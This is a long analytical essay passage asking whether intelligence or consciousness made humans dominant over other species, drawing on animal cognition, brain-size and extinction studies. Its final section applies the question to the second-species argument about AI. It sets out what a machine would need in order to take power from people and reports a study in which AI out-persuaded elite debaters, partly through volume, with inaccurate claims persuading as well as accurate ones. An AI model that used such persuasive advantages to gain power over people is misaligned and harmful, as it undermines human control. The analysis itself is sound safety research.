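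Jays store food in the wild, so this may be a specialised skill. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave five ravens tasks that wild ravens don't face. The birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food. Later, with the box out of sight, they could take one object from a tray. They usually took the stone, though it was useless until the box returned. They also saved tokens to trade with a person for food later, and they planned in this way over delays of up to 17 hours.

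The stone had led to food during training, so the ravens may simply have learned to value it, as Gruber's crows may have learned to value theirs. Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated an animal that learned only in this way, and its choices resembled the ravens', so the ravens' results are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. The jays' behavior is harder to explain this way, especially in the breakfast experiments, where they had no earlier chance to learn that storing food in a particular compartment would help them later.

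An animal might plan perfectly without reliving its past or picturing its future. Most people know when and where they were born, but nobody relives the event. A jay could likewise know that the worms in the left-hand tray are old without re-experiencing the moment it hid them. Clayton and Dickinson therefore called the ability "episodic-like" memory. LeDoux approves of the term because it avoids a claim that nobody can prove.

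This objection preserves Tulving's belief that only humans have autonoetic consciousness, or awareness of themselves in time. But if jays can remember what happened and when, and store food for a particular morning, without such awareness, then that much foresight doesn't require it.

### Seeing without knowing it

Some of the best evidence about what consciousness adds comes from people with blindsight. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual information enters the cortex, and say that they see nothing in part of their field of view. Yet when researchers ask them to guess where something appeared there or which way it moved, they are often right. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that they feel they are only guessing. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) described a man who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain but could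 walk down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any.

Monkeys with similar damage behave in much the same way. Nicholas Humphrey, who proposed that introspection evolved for predicting other people, spent years working with Helen, a macaque without a visual cortex. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, report that she became rather good at using vision to guide her behaviour. In *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995), Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with damage on one side of the brain. The monkeys could accurately touch the place where a light had appeared on the affected side of their vision. But when they could also signal that there had been no light, they did, as though they hadn't seen anything.

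However, a monkey's "no" may not mean the same thing as a person's. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* points out that a patient answering yes or no is describing an experience, whereas a monkey is trying to earn a reward. One patient, G.Y., was biased towards answering "no" until the researchers told him to guess if he was unsure. Some of what looks like missing awareness may therefore be caution about saying "yes".

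Blindsight shows that a brain can use sight to guide movement when the person reports no visual experience. But the philosopher Ned Block observed that a thirsty person with blindsight won't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field unless someone prompts a guess. The person has lost both the experience of seeing the glass and access to the visual information, which no longer reaches the parts of the mind that reason, make plans and start actions. Either loss could explain the failure to reach, so this case doesn't establish that experience is what lets people act on what they see.

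To separate access from experience, Block imagined someone with "superblindsight", who has learned to guess what is in his blind field without prompting. He would just know that there was a glass on his left, and would reach for it, without any visual experience of it. If superblindsight is possible, access to visual information is enough to guide such actions without experience, but nobody has found a clear case.

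### Monkeys and the brief star

Ben-Haim and colleagues looked for the difference between conscious and unconscious sight in healthy animals. They began with 36 people, who had to guess which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. A star appeared beside one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When it appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it, they reported seeing nothing, yet did worse than chance, evidently because the star drew them towards the wrong chest.

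Rhesus monkeys showed the same pattern. They learned to choose the side opposite the visible star, but with the brief one they were right only 43.5 per cent of the time and didn't improve over hundreds of trials. In another version, monkeys had to move their eyes to a target opposite the star. Showing the star for longer made them faster, and showing it very briefly made them slower. *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2021) concludes that monkeys have both unconscious processing and "functional human-like visual awareness".

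A sudden flash automatically draws the eyes towards it. To use the flash as a sign that the reward is somewhere else, an animal has to act flexibly, holding back that response and applying what it has learned. People and monkeys could do this only when the flash lasted long enough for people to report seeing it.

Writing twenty years after his own memory experiment, Hampton argues in *Animal consciousness* that the star experiment doesn't bring researchers much closer to understanding consciousness. People can learn grammatical patterns and complicated movements unconsciously, so it is unclear why looking away from a star should require awareness. A theory of what consciousness does would have to explain the difference. He also rejects the claim that the experiment strictly separates two systems, because the researchers varied only how long the cue lasted and used a single kind of test.

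Gutfreund adds that the argument is circular. The researchers know that humans are conscious of the longer cue because people say so. To apply this to monkeys, they have to assume that a monkey that responds as humans do is also conscious of the cue, which is what they wanted to find out. A longer cue also produces a stronger signal, which can enter working memory and override a reflex whether or not the animal feels anything.

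The difficulty goes beyond this experiment. To find out what experience adds, researchers would need to compare two animals with access to the same information, only one of which has the experience. But they recognise experience by a report or some other controlled response, which an animal can give only if it has access to the information. So in every test that shows experience having an effect, access is having an effect too.

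### What consciousness might be for

Researchers who study the evolution of consciousness usually assume that it has a function and ask what that might be. Fitch and colleagues introduced a collection of proposed answers in 2025. Many of the contributors think consciousness makes behaviour more flexible, but they disagree about how.

Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg link consciousness to learning. In their view, conscious animals can learn about almost any combination of sights, sounds and actions and use that knowledge later. Other researchers emphasise choices in the present. An antelope at a waterhole may be thirsty, hungry and afraid of a lion at once, and feelings might let it compare these needs on a single scale. Shore crabs make similar trade-offs. They normally hide from bright light, but a crab that has had an electric shock in its shelter may stay in the light, depending on how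 bright the light is and how strong the shock was. A third group, drawing heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes that consciousness organises recent events into a coherent present.

Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor distinguish three types of consciousness with different functions, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2025). Basic arousal, which includes pain, alerts the body to danger. General alertness lets an animal focus on one thing among many, such as the smell of smoke during a conversation. Reflexive self-consciousness lets people and perhaps some other animals think about themselves.

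LeDoux also distinguishes three kinds of consciousness, which he takes from Tulving. He ties each to a type of memory and to parts of the brain that evolved at different times. The table shows which mammals he thinks might have each kind, though he calls these suggestions highly speculative.

| Kind of consciousness | What it might add | Mammals that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Anoetic: an unspoken sense of one's body and mental states as one's own | More flexible ways of finding food, avoiding danger and choosing mates | All mammals |
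| Noetic: explicit awareness of facts and concepts | Use of mental models to predict the results of actions | Primates |
| Autonoetic: awareness of oneself as existing through time | Anticipation of possible futures | Humans |

Many animals share most of the proposed functions. If feelings help a crab choose between light and shelter, they may explain why crabs survive, but not why humans dominate them. Only the last row of LeDoux's table describes something distinctively human. The capacity in the middle row is close to the causal intelligence that Tooby and DeVore emphasise, and LeDoux thinks other primates may have a wordless version of it.

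Consciousness may have no function of its own. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) describes two related views: that consciousness is unnecessary for most behaviour, and that it is a by-product of complex brains. The paper assumes the opposite for research purposes but says the question has no definite answer. Some abilities that people associate with consciousness work without it. According to *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues* (2026), a signal shown to only one eye can attract a person's attention even though people usually can't tell which eye received it.

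Fitch and colleagues reply to the by-product view with an argument about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Natural selection can only favour traits that affect what an animal does. If the painfulness of pain is what makes an animal avoid a place where it was hurt, a creature without that feeling would go back, so it wouldn't behave like the original animal. So if experience has a function that nothing else can perform, zombies are impossible. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify such a function.

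### Learning to know one's own mind

Explicit metacognition, in which one can tell others how sure one is, may seem more likely to be distinctively human than the unspoken kind that Hampton's monkeys showed. A hunter who can say "I'm sure about the tracks but not about the wind" helps her companions decide how much to rely on each judgment. If two people disagree, they can follow the one with better reason to be confident.

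Birch and Heyes think that children learn from other people how to imitate, and they suggest that explicit metacognition is learned in the same way. On their account, explicit metacognition developed after early humans could follow explicit rules about whom to copy, as groups with better ways of sharing knowledge attracted more learners.

In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues (2020) accept that other animals monitor their own thinking and that some of this ability is inherited. But they argue that a child also has to learn what a feeling of uncertainty means and how to express it, and that parents and teachers can help with both. If they are right, explicit metacognition should differ between societies that teach it differently. This is still a hypothesis, and an inherited ability could also need practice.

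If Birch and Heyes are right, this kind of self-knowledge would be partly a product of culture, which reverses the order Baumeister and Masicampo propose. Once consciousness of one's own mind appeared, it might still have sped up culture, but it couldn't explain how cumulative culture began.

### A dilemma for the consciousness view

These findings create a dilemma for anyone who thinks consciousness made humans dominant. If consciousness means experience in general, many other animals probably have it, so it doesn't distinguish humans from the species they dominate. If it means a special kind, such as awareness of one's own future, the abilities that go with it seem to explain the dominance. For example, people stored grain because they could anticipate the winter, and saying that they anticipated it consciously doesn't obviously explain anything more.

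A defender can reply that the second half of the dilemma separates foresight from consciousness, which may be inseparable in animals. Perhaps a human brain can anticipate a distant winter only by producing an experience of it. People would then have stored grain because they had foresight, and they would have had foresight because they were conscious. Consciousness would still help explain the stored grain, just as burning coal explains why a steam train moves even though the turning wheels carry it along the track. A machine might still plan without consciousness, as an electric train runs without coal.

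The reply is reasonable, and both blindsight and the star experiments are consistent with it. In both cases, flexible behaviour disappears when people stop reporting experience, as a defender would expect. But access disappears at the same time, so these cases don't confirm the reply.

It is less convincing for autonoetic consciousness, because some people have the ability without the awareness. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (2012), Donna Kwan and colleagues gave Tulving's patient K.C. choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. K.C. couldn't imagine what he would do with the money, but he weighed present against future about as consistently as other people did, and his willingness to wait was within the normal range. Choosing between sums of money is much simpler than organising a harvest, but the result suggests that K.C. might have saved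 some of the grain for later.

*Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults* (Daniela Palombo and colleagues, 2015) describes three healthy adults who have never been able to vividly relive events from their own lives. They learn and remember facts normally and manage everyday life without difficulty. They may still have a weaker awareness of themselves in time, and other people could help them plan. But if humans needed vivid reliving to store food, build cities and control other species, people without it should find ordinary life much harder than these three do.

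## Whether intelligence brings ecological success

If intelligence made humans dominant, it should help other species succeed too, and human dominance should have grown as human intelligence did. Biologists have tested the first prediction on hundreds of species. Fossils and archaeology offer a rougher test of the second.

### Brain size as a stand-in for intelligence

Nobody has given the same broad set of mental tests to hundreds of species, so most studies of intelligence and survival use brain size instead, which researchers can measure from a skull even when the species is extinct. They also have some reason to expect large brains to be useful. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and natural selection should shrink an organ that needs so much energy unless it brings some benefit.

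Large animals tend to have large brains whatever their abilities. A sperm whale's brain can weigh 9 kilograms, while a desert ant's weighs less than a thousandth of a gram. Researchers therefore often use relative brain size, which is how far a species' brain size falls above or below what is typical for an animal of its body mass.

It isn't clear whether relative or absolute brain size better predicts ability. MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species and found that absolute brain volume predicted the scores best. In one task, an animal learned to find food in a certain place, then watched an experimenter move it, and failed if it went back to the old place. In the other, the animal learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food it could see.

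That result depends heavily on monkeys and apes. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, brain size was related to scores in that group but not in other mammals, and no other group clearly beat chance on the first task. Both tasks also test a fairly simple ability, holding back a movement. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes this from the more demanding kind of self-control, giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of MacLean's comparison but doubts that it shows how self-control evolved.

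Relative brain size was a better predictor in an experiment with carnivores. Researchers gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a steel mesh box containing food, scaled to the animal's size, and 49 opened it. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites the experiment as evidence that relative brain size predicts problem-solving, though it calls the general idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial". There were many exceptions. Bears and members of the dog family both have large brains for their bodies, but nine of 13 bears opened the box, compared with only six of 25 members of the dog family. Hyenas have relatively small brains, yet two of seven opened it.

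Brains of the same size can also contain very different numbers of nerve cells. Crows and their relatives do about as well as much larger-brained primates on some tasks, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* suggests that this is because the birds have a similar number of nerve cells in the part of the brain that corresponds to the cortex. Researchers have counted nerve cells in few species, so brain size remains the usual measure. It can reveal broad trends among many species but is much too crude to rank two particular ones.

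### Larger brains and survival

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, larger brains help animals survive in new or changing environments by making their behaviour more flexible. For example, a bird that can learn to eat unfamiliar food may survive a winter when its usual food runs out.

People have accidentally provided a good test of the hypothesis by releasing birds all over the world. In 2005 researchers examined 645 introductions of 195 bird species and found that species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves. They accounted for the effort people put into each introduction, since releasing more birds improves a species' chances. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* looked at behaviour more directly and found that, among 247 introduced species, those that more often invented new behaviours were more likely to settle.

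The pattern extends beyond birds but has exceptions. *Smart Moves* found that introduced amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains did better in six of seven regions. In Australasia the smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there is too scarce to fuel a large brain. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that brain size had no effect on which parrots established themselves in the United States, and that only the time since their first introduction mattered. The paper describes its analysis as cursory, and differences among parrots may be too small to reveal an effect.

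Birds with larger brains for their body size also tend to live longer. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, compared adult death rates in 303 wild populations of 224 bird species and found lower rates in species with relatively large brains. They estimated brain size for 40 of the species from close relatives, but leaving those species out didn't change the conclusion. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, studied 384 species and found that those with relatively large brains tended to have longer maximum lifespans, after allowing for differences in body size and reproduction.

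These correlations don't show that cleverness keeps the birds alive. The cause could run the other way, since a species that already lives a long time can spend longer growing a large brain. Traffic deaths provide a more specific clue. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 dead birds from 251 species that people had brought to a taxidermist. Those killed by traffic had relatively small brains, but their hearts, livers and lungs were no different in size from those of the other birds. If the smaller-brained birds had been in poor condition, their other organs might have been smaller too.

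An ability can be useful in places where it did not evolve. According to Birding Wire, Fristoe and Botero found that large-brained birds coped better in variable environments but had often evolved their large brains in stable ones. The same could be true of humans, whose brains reached their present size long before people settled most of the world.

The evidence for the hypothesis is reasonably good, at least for birds. But a starling that learns to find food in a new country hasn't gained control over anything there, and people chose to take it there.

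### Larger brains and extinction

A trait that keeps individuals alive can still put their species at risk. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 mammal species. They scored each species from 0 to 4 according to its official conservation status, then used a statistical method that separates a trait's direct effects from its effects through other traits. Brain size had no direct effect on extinction risk across the whole sample. But species with relatively large brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both were associated with higher risk. Among primates, larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk.

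Large brains take energy that an animal could otherwise use for reproduction, as González-Suárez explained to Inside Science. In an experiment, guppies bred for larger brains had 19 per cent fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones. In marsupials, litter size is the only trait clearly linked to brain size, according to *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation*, and larger-brained species have smaller litters.

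Larger brains can lower a species' death rate and still endanger it. Suppose, for example, that two species both have room for their populations to grow.

| Per 100 animals per year | Smaller-brained species | Larger-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 50 | 15 |
| Deaths without hunting | 30 | 8 |
| Change without hunting | +20 | +7 |
| Change if hunters kill another 10 | +10 | −3 |

Even with hunting, an animal of the larger-brained species is less than half as likely to die in a given year as one of the other species. Yet the larger-brained species breeds too slowly to make up for the extra deaths, and its population falls by 3 per cent a year, which would halve it in about 23 years. The other species' population continues to grow.

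Birds seem to avoid much of this cost. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite evidence that large brains don't raise extinction risk in birds, and suggest that mothers often have help feeding their chicks, so a larger brain needn't mean fewer young. Some primates may offset the cost too. *Slowly but Surely* found that young primates survive better in larger-brained species, which makes up for some of the delay before they breed.

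The effect of brain size also seems to have changed over time. The biologist Eric Abelson found that among several hundred living mammals, larger-brained species are more often endangered, with small mammals apparently faring worst (Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*). But he also found that a larger brain lowered the odds of extinction for most carnivores over the past 40 million years. Doubling brain size lowered those odds considerably for a weasel-sized carnivore but made little difference for the largest tenth of species. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Abelson attributes the reversal to humans, who have changed what drives animals extinct.

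Human arrival alone can't explain the reversal, because larger brains apparently still helped mammals survive when people first spread around the world. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The survivors' brains were 83 per cent larger for their body size. The difference fell to 53 per cent after allowing for the animals' major groups, and to 14 per cent after correcting more fully for how closely they were related.

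Much of the difference therefore depends on which branches of the family tree died out. Giant ground sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and the largest marsupials all had small brains. They also lived in South America or Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters, so it is hard to tell whether they died out because of that or because they were slow to learn. Body size remained the most important factor throughout.

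These findings can all be true. Flexible behaviour may have helped animals cope with a changing climate or a few hunters with spears. It is much less useful against guns, fences and the loss of an entire forest, where how fast a species breeds matters more. People hunt or otherwise exploit 228 of the 273 species with a listed threat in Gonzalez-Voyer's study, so it mostly shows what happens to large-brained mammals when a more powerful species exploits them.

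### Elephants and moths

AI Impacts lists several objections to the second-species argument, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them in any sense. If intelligence generally produced dominance, we would expect dolphins to control fish and crows to control sparrows.

Part of the reply is that elephants have little reason to control moths, because their needs seldom conflict. An elephant can eat, drink and raise a calf whatever moths do. Elephants affect moths when they push over trees and open up woodland, but not in order to compete with them. Animals that compete for the same food make a better test. Dembitzer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that dingoes outcompeted the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, on mainland Australia partly because dingoes had larger brains. But this case is uncertain, because people brought the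 dingoes to Australia and may have killed thylacines themselves.

The objection, like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, refutes the claim that any advantage in intelligence gives one species control over another, but not the claim that a very large advantage does so when the species also has hands, language and companions to work with. Defenders of the second claim need to explain why the benefits should appear so suddenly, since an elephant's extra intelligence apparently brings it almost no control.

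The cognitive niche hypothesis suggests that a gradual rise in the rate of invention could make little difference for a long time, until predators began to invent hunting methods faster than their prey could adapt. A prey species with a new generation every five years has 10,000 generations to evolve a defence if its predators invent a new method every 50,000 years, but only ten if they invent one every 50 years. The culture explanation also implies a threshold, because in Henrich's model skills build up only when enough people learn from one another.

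A threshold would explain why intelligence helps many animals survive but has made only one species dominant. But humans are the only species above the supposed threshold, so nobody can tell how high it is, or whether the decisive step was greater intelligence rather than language or better social learning. A defender of the claim could also dismiss any counterexample by saying that the animal wasn't intelligent enough. To avoid this, the defender would have to say how an animal just short of the threshold should behave.

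### Klotz's argument from persistence

Klotz accepts that humans are dominant but challenges the value of intelligence by measuring success by how long a lineage lasts. He chose this measure partly because a species that dies out can't achieve anything else. Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and sharks more than 400 million, and neither has anything like general intelligence.

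The comparison is unfair because it sets one young species against whole lineages. The horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago weren't the same species as today's. If related species count together, humans should be counted with the other mammals, which have existed for over 200 million years. Klotz also picked the longest-lasting lineages. Almost every species in history lacked general intelligence, including nearly all those that died out. He is right that a lineage can last without intelligence, but his examples are weak evidence of whether intelligence shortens or lengthens a lineage's life.

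Klotz's second argument is that intelligence brought no advantage during mass extinctions, when conditions were at their most severe. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species. Small animals that ate many kinds of food, burrowed or lived in water had a better chance of surviving, and similar traits had helped animals survive the even worse extinction 252 million years ago. The mammals that survived the impact had modest brains. Mammal brains grew only afterwards, as mammals moved into the places that dinosaurs had left empty.

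But Klotz relies partly on palaeontologists' lists of traits that helped animals survive, which don't include intelligence. A trait can be missing from such a list because nobody tested it. When Dembitzer and colleagues included brain size in their analysis of more recent extinctions, their predictions improved. Klotz also concedes that no species in the earlier disasters was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid, and that a more advanced one might do better. He calls this possibility speculative, but it leaves a serious gap in an argument about general intelligence, because none of the animals he discusses had general intelligence.

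Finally, Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He may be overstating how unusual such a threat is. Cyanobacteria released oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and some geologists think it also caused an ice age that covered most of the planet. Still, no other animal has acquired so many ways of destroying itself so quickly.

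Even if Klotz is right, he hasn't shown that intelligence fails to produce dominance, because a species could control others without surviving for long, or the reverse. Horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions of years, yet people now catch them for bait and bleed them to test medicines. Humans might control most large animals for a few thousand years and then die out in a nuclear war. The danger Klotz describes comes from the same power that makes humans dominant, so his last argument fits the intelligence explanation rather well.

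### The timeline of human expansion

If the growth of the human brain led directly to dominance, the two should have happened at about the same time. The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists dispute several of them.

| Years ago | What happened |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | Earliest known *Homo sapiens*, with brains about as large as today's |
| 77,000 | Evidence of symbolic thought and complex tools in southern Africa |
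| 60,000 to 50,000 | Main spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa, after smaller and earlier movements |
| 50,000 to 10,000 | Loss of many large mammals, especially in Australia and the Americas |
| 40,000 | Disappearance of the Neanderthals |
| 12,000 to 10,000 | Beginnings of farming |
| 250 | Beginnings of modern industry |

People therefore had modern-sized brains for some 240,000 years before they spread across the world, and for about 290,000 before they farmed. Klotz puts the population at perhaps a few hundred thousand as recently as 70,000 years ago. An observer at that time would have had little reason to expect humans to come to dominate other species.

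Neanderthals had brains as large as people's today, perhaps slightly larger on average, though their bodies were also heavier. They made good tools, used fire and hunted large animals in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. But they never spread around the world, and they disappeared after *Homo sapiens* arrived, leaving some of their genes in people alive today. A brain that large was evidently not enough for dominance. Brain size is a poor guide to ability, though, so the comparison doesn't show that Neanderthals were as intelligent as *Homo sapiens*.

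The extinction of large mammals may be the first sign of human power on a global scale. The main evidence that humans were responsible is that the losses were worst on continents that people were settling for the first time. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost fewer. Many of the extinct lineages had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. But the climate was changing rapidly, especially between about 25,000 and 12,000 years ago, which reduced the habitat of many species. Dembitzer and colleagues note that some researchers blame a combination of hunting and climate change.

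The cause of extinction is easier to identify in New Zealand. Polynesian settlers arrived about 700 years ago, and the moa, flightless birds that were in some cases taller than a person, died out within roughly two centuries, without a comparable change in climate. This shows that people without guns or metal could wipe out large animals quickly. It doesn't prove that people did the same in Australia or North America, which are far larger and were settled much earlier.

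Hunters could have caused such losses without meaning to. If a species breeds slowly, killing a few extra animals each year may be enough to wipe it out, possibly without any single generation noticing much change. The people who banned commercial whaling, by contrast, chose the effect they had on other species.

### Explaining the delay

Someone who thinks intelligence made humans dominant could say that human minds kept changing after human brains stopped getting bigger, and there is some evidence for this. The earliest *Homo sapiens* had longer, lower skulls than modern humans, and the rounder modern shape developed gradually, reaching its present form within the past 100,000 years or so. Parts of the brain may have been reorganised, perhaps improving language or planning, although nobody can infer such abilities from the shape of a skull.

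A sudden genetic improvement in intelligence about 50,000 years ago, just before people spread across the world, is less plausible. Some populations in Africa began to separate from the ancestors of other living people well over 100,000 years ago, and all living populations have language, art and complicated tools. Unless the improvement later spread through every population, the main abilities behind these must be older than the separation. People would then have had most of their intelligence long before they became globally dominant.

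The culture explanation accounts for the delay more easily. If Henrich's model is right, skills would have built up slowly while groups were small and had little contact with each other. Better skills could support a larger population, which would speed up progress. This would produce a long period of slow, uneven growth followed by a much faster rise, which is roughly what happened.

But culture alone doesn't explain when farming began. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of one another, after some 290,000 years without it. It seems unlikely that they all happened to gain the necessary knowledge at about the same time. The climate had just become warmer and more stable, and some archaeologists think that farming was impractical before then. If so, part of the delay was due to the climate rather than to human minds or societies.

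The consciousness explanation depends on when the relevant kind of consciousness appeared. If people have been aware of their own future for 300,000 years, that awareness, like large brains, didn't quickly lead to farming or cities. If it appeared later, it could explain the change, but its appearance is hard to date because experience doesn't fossilize. The objects from 77,000 years ago suggest that people used symbols, but not necessarily that they could imagine their own old age. Defenders of Tulving's view could say that awareness of the future was necessary but that people still needed time to build up knowledge. That is reasonable, but then culture explains the delay.

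The timeline rules out the idea that a fixed trait of individuals brought global dominance as soon as it appeared, but such a trait may still have been necessary. Reading depends on the brain, yet literacy took thousands of years to spread after the invention of writing. The timeline also fits badly with the idea that people became powerful just after crossing a high threshold of individual intelligence, because most of the increase in power came too recently for inherited abilities to have changed much.

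### Dominance before intelligence

The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that dominance came before greater intelligence. In his account, human ancestors first gained some mastery over the dangers of nature, and competition with one another then made them intelligent. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, developed this idea into the ecological dominance and social competition model. They find that hypotheses based on hunting or a variable climate don't satisfactorily explain why human intelligence evolved.

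The model begins with early humans who were already better than most animals at getting food and avoiding predators. As fewer of them died from hunger and attacks, their success in raising children depended more on how well they competed with other people. Like chimpanzees, they competed in coalitions of relatives and allies who supported one another. Someone who could keep allies, detect a plot and guess what a rival would do next had an advantage.

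This kind of competition has no obvious end. If one group becomes better at deceiving its neighbours, the neighbours' descendants will evolve to be better at detecting deception, and the advantage disappears. Selection can then continue to favour greater intelligence for as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of a larger brain. A thicker coat, by contrast, will protect an animal's descendants from the cold as well as it protects the animal, because winters don't get colder in response. Alexander's model explains better than the cognitive niche hypothesis why people have so much more mental ability than they seem to need to outwit prey such as armadillos.

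"Ecological dominance" has a weaker meaning in this model than elsewhere in this discussion. Flinn and colleagues use the term for how far a species has escaped outside threats such as predators and famine, compared with threats from its own members. A population could escape most of its predators and still have very little control over other species. Alexander's model suggests that modest security led to social competition, competition led to greater intelligence, and intelligence helped produce the control that people have now. It therefore doesn't show that humans took control of the world before they became intelligent.

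Some of the evidence fits Alexander's account. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the past two or three million years, while those of other apes changed much less. A self-reinforcing arms race could explain why this growth lasted so long. Some researchers have linked the growth to the decline of East Africa's large carnivores, which began more than a million years ago. They suggest that early humans were stealing the carnivores' kills, which would be an early sign of the mastery Alexander described. Others attribute the decline to changes in vegetation. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* also kept evolving larger brains after their lineages separated, as they might if each had its own arms race. But other factors, such as richer food and a greater reliance on learned skills, could have produced much the same growth.

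Comparisons between living species provide weaker support. Across primates, species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in complex thought. This supports the general idea that social life favours intelligence, but later studies have disagreed about whether group size or diet matters more. In MacLean's comparison, dietary variety predicted a species' scores better than group size did, and group size didn't predict which carnivores opened the puzzle box. However, group size is a crude measure of what Alexander had in mind, since a herd of thousands may have no coalitions. Neither experiment tested the ability to outwit a rival.

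The model also has to explain how the process started. Early humans were small and slow, and predators sometimes ate them. If stone tools, cooperation and fire made them safer, they must already have had unusual abilities, whose origin still needs explaining. Fire in particular may have come too late to start the arms race, because clear evidence of its regular use becomes common only about 400,000 years ago, after most of the growth in brain size.

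Other animals have also escaped most of their predators. Killer whales have no natural enemies and live in close social groups, and healthy adult elephants have little to fear except people. Both are intelligent, but neither has gone through anything like the human arms race. A defender of the model could say that it also requires hands, or competition in the right kind of coalition. These requirements are plausible, but each one makes the model harder to test, because the list eventually describes only humans.

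Flinn and colleagues accept that strong or direct tests are difficult with current evidence. One useful test would be to date the fall in deaths from predators and hunger, perhaps using tooth marks on fossil bones and signs of poor growth in teeth. If the fall came well before the main growth of the brain, Alexander's order of events would be more likely. If brains had already grown most of the way while predators were still a leading cause of death, competition among people would poorly explain how that growth began.

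## Whether intelligence alone could give machines power over people

Early humans already had bodies, needs and companions when they became more intelligent. A machine might have none of these, so greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily do for it what it may have done for people. To take power from people, as the second-species argument predicts, a machine would have to meet three requirements:

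1. Ability: it can outdo people at the tasks that decide conflicts, such as planning, persuasion and research.
2. An aim: it pursues something that power over people would help it achieve.
3. Means: it can act on the world, for instance through computers, money, machinery or people who do what it asks.

A chess program can beat anyone at chess but would gain nothing from power over people. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement may want to run the country and know how, but has no way to do it. Human ancestors had needs that conflicted with those of other animals, and hands to act with, long before their brains reached today's size.

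### What machines can do

Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is almost by definition the ability to achieve goals, but developers usually measure something narrower. By 2026 the best AI systems could solve research-level mathematics problems and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. Excellent mathematicians seldom hold much power, however, and these tasks usually have a clear goal and a way to check the answer, both of which a struggle for control of a country lacks.

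Persuasion is more closely connected with power, since people who can win over voters, officials or employees can get a lot done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the statement again. The human experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

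The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

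The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The gap narrowed slightly, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The AI's lead seems to have come from the quantity of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

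A machine might therefore defeat people just by working faster, without being any wiser. By Legg and Hutter's definition, speed adds to intelligence whenever it helps an agent achieve its goals. But if intelligence means something like Tooby and DeVore's causal intelligence, the machine in these results won mainly through an advantage other than intelligence.

The effect extended to behaviour in a separate experiment, in which people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

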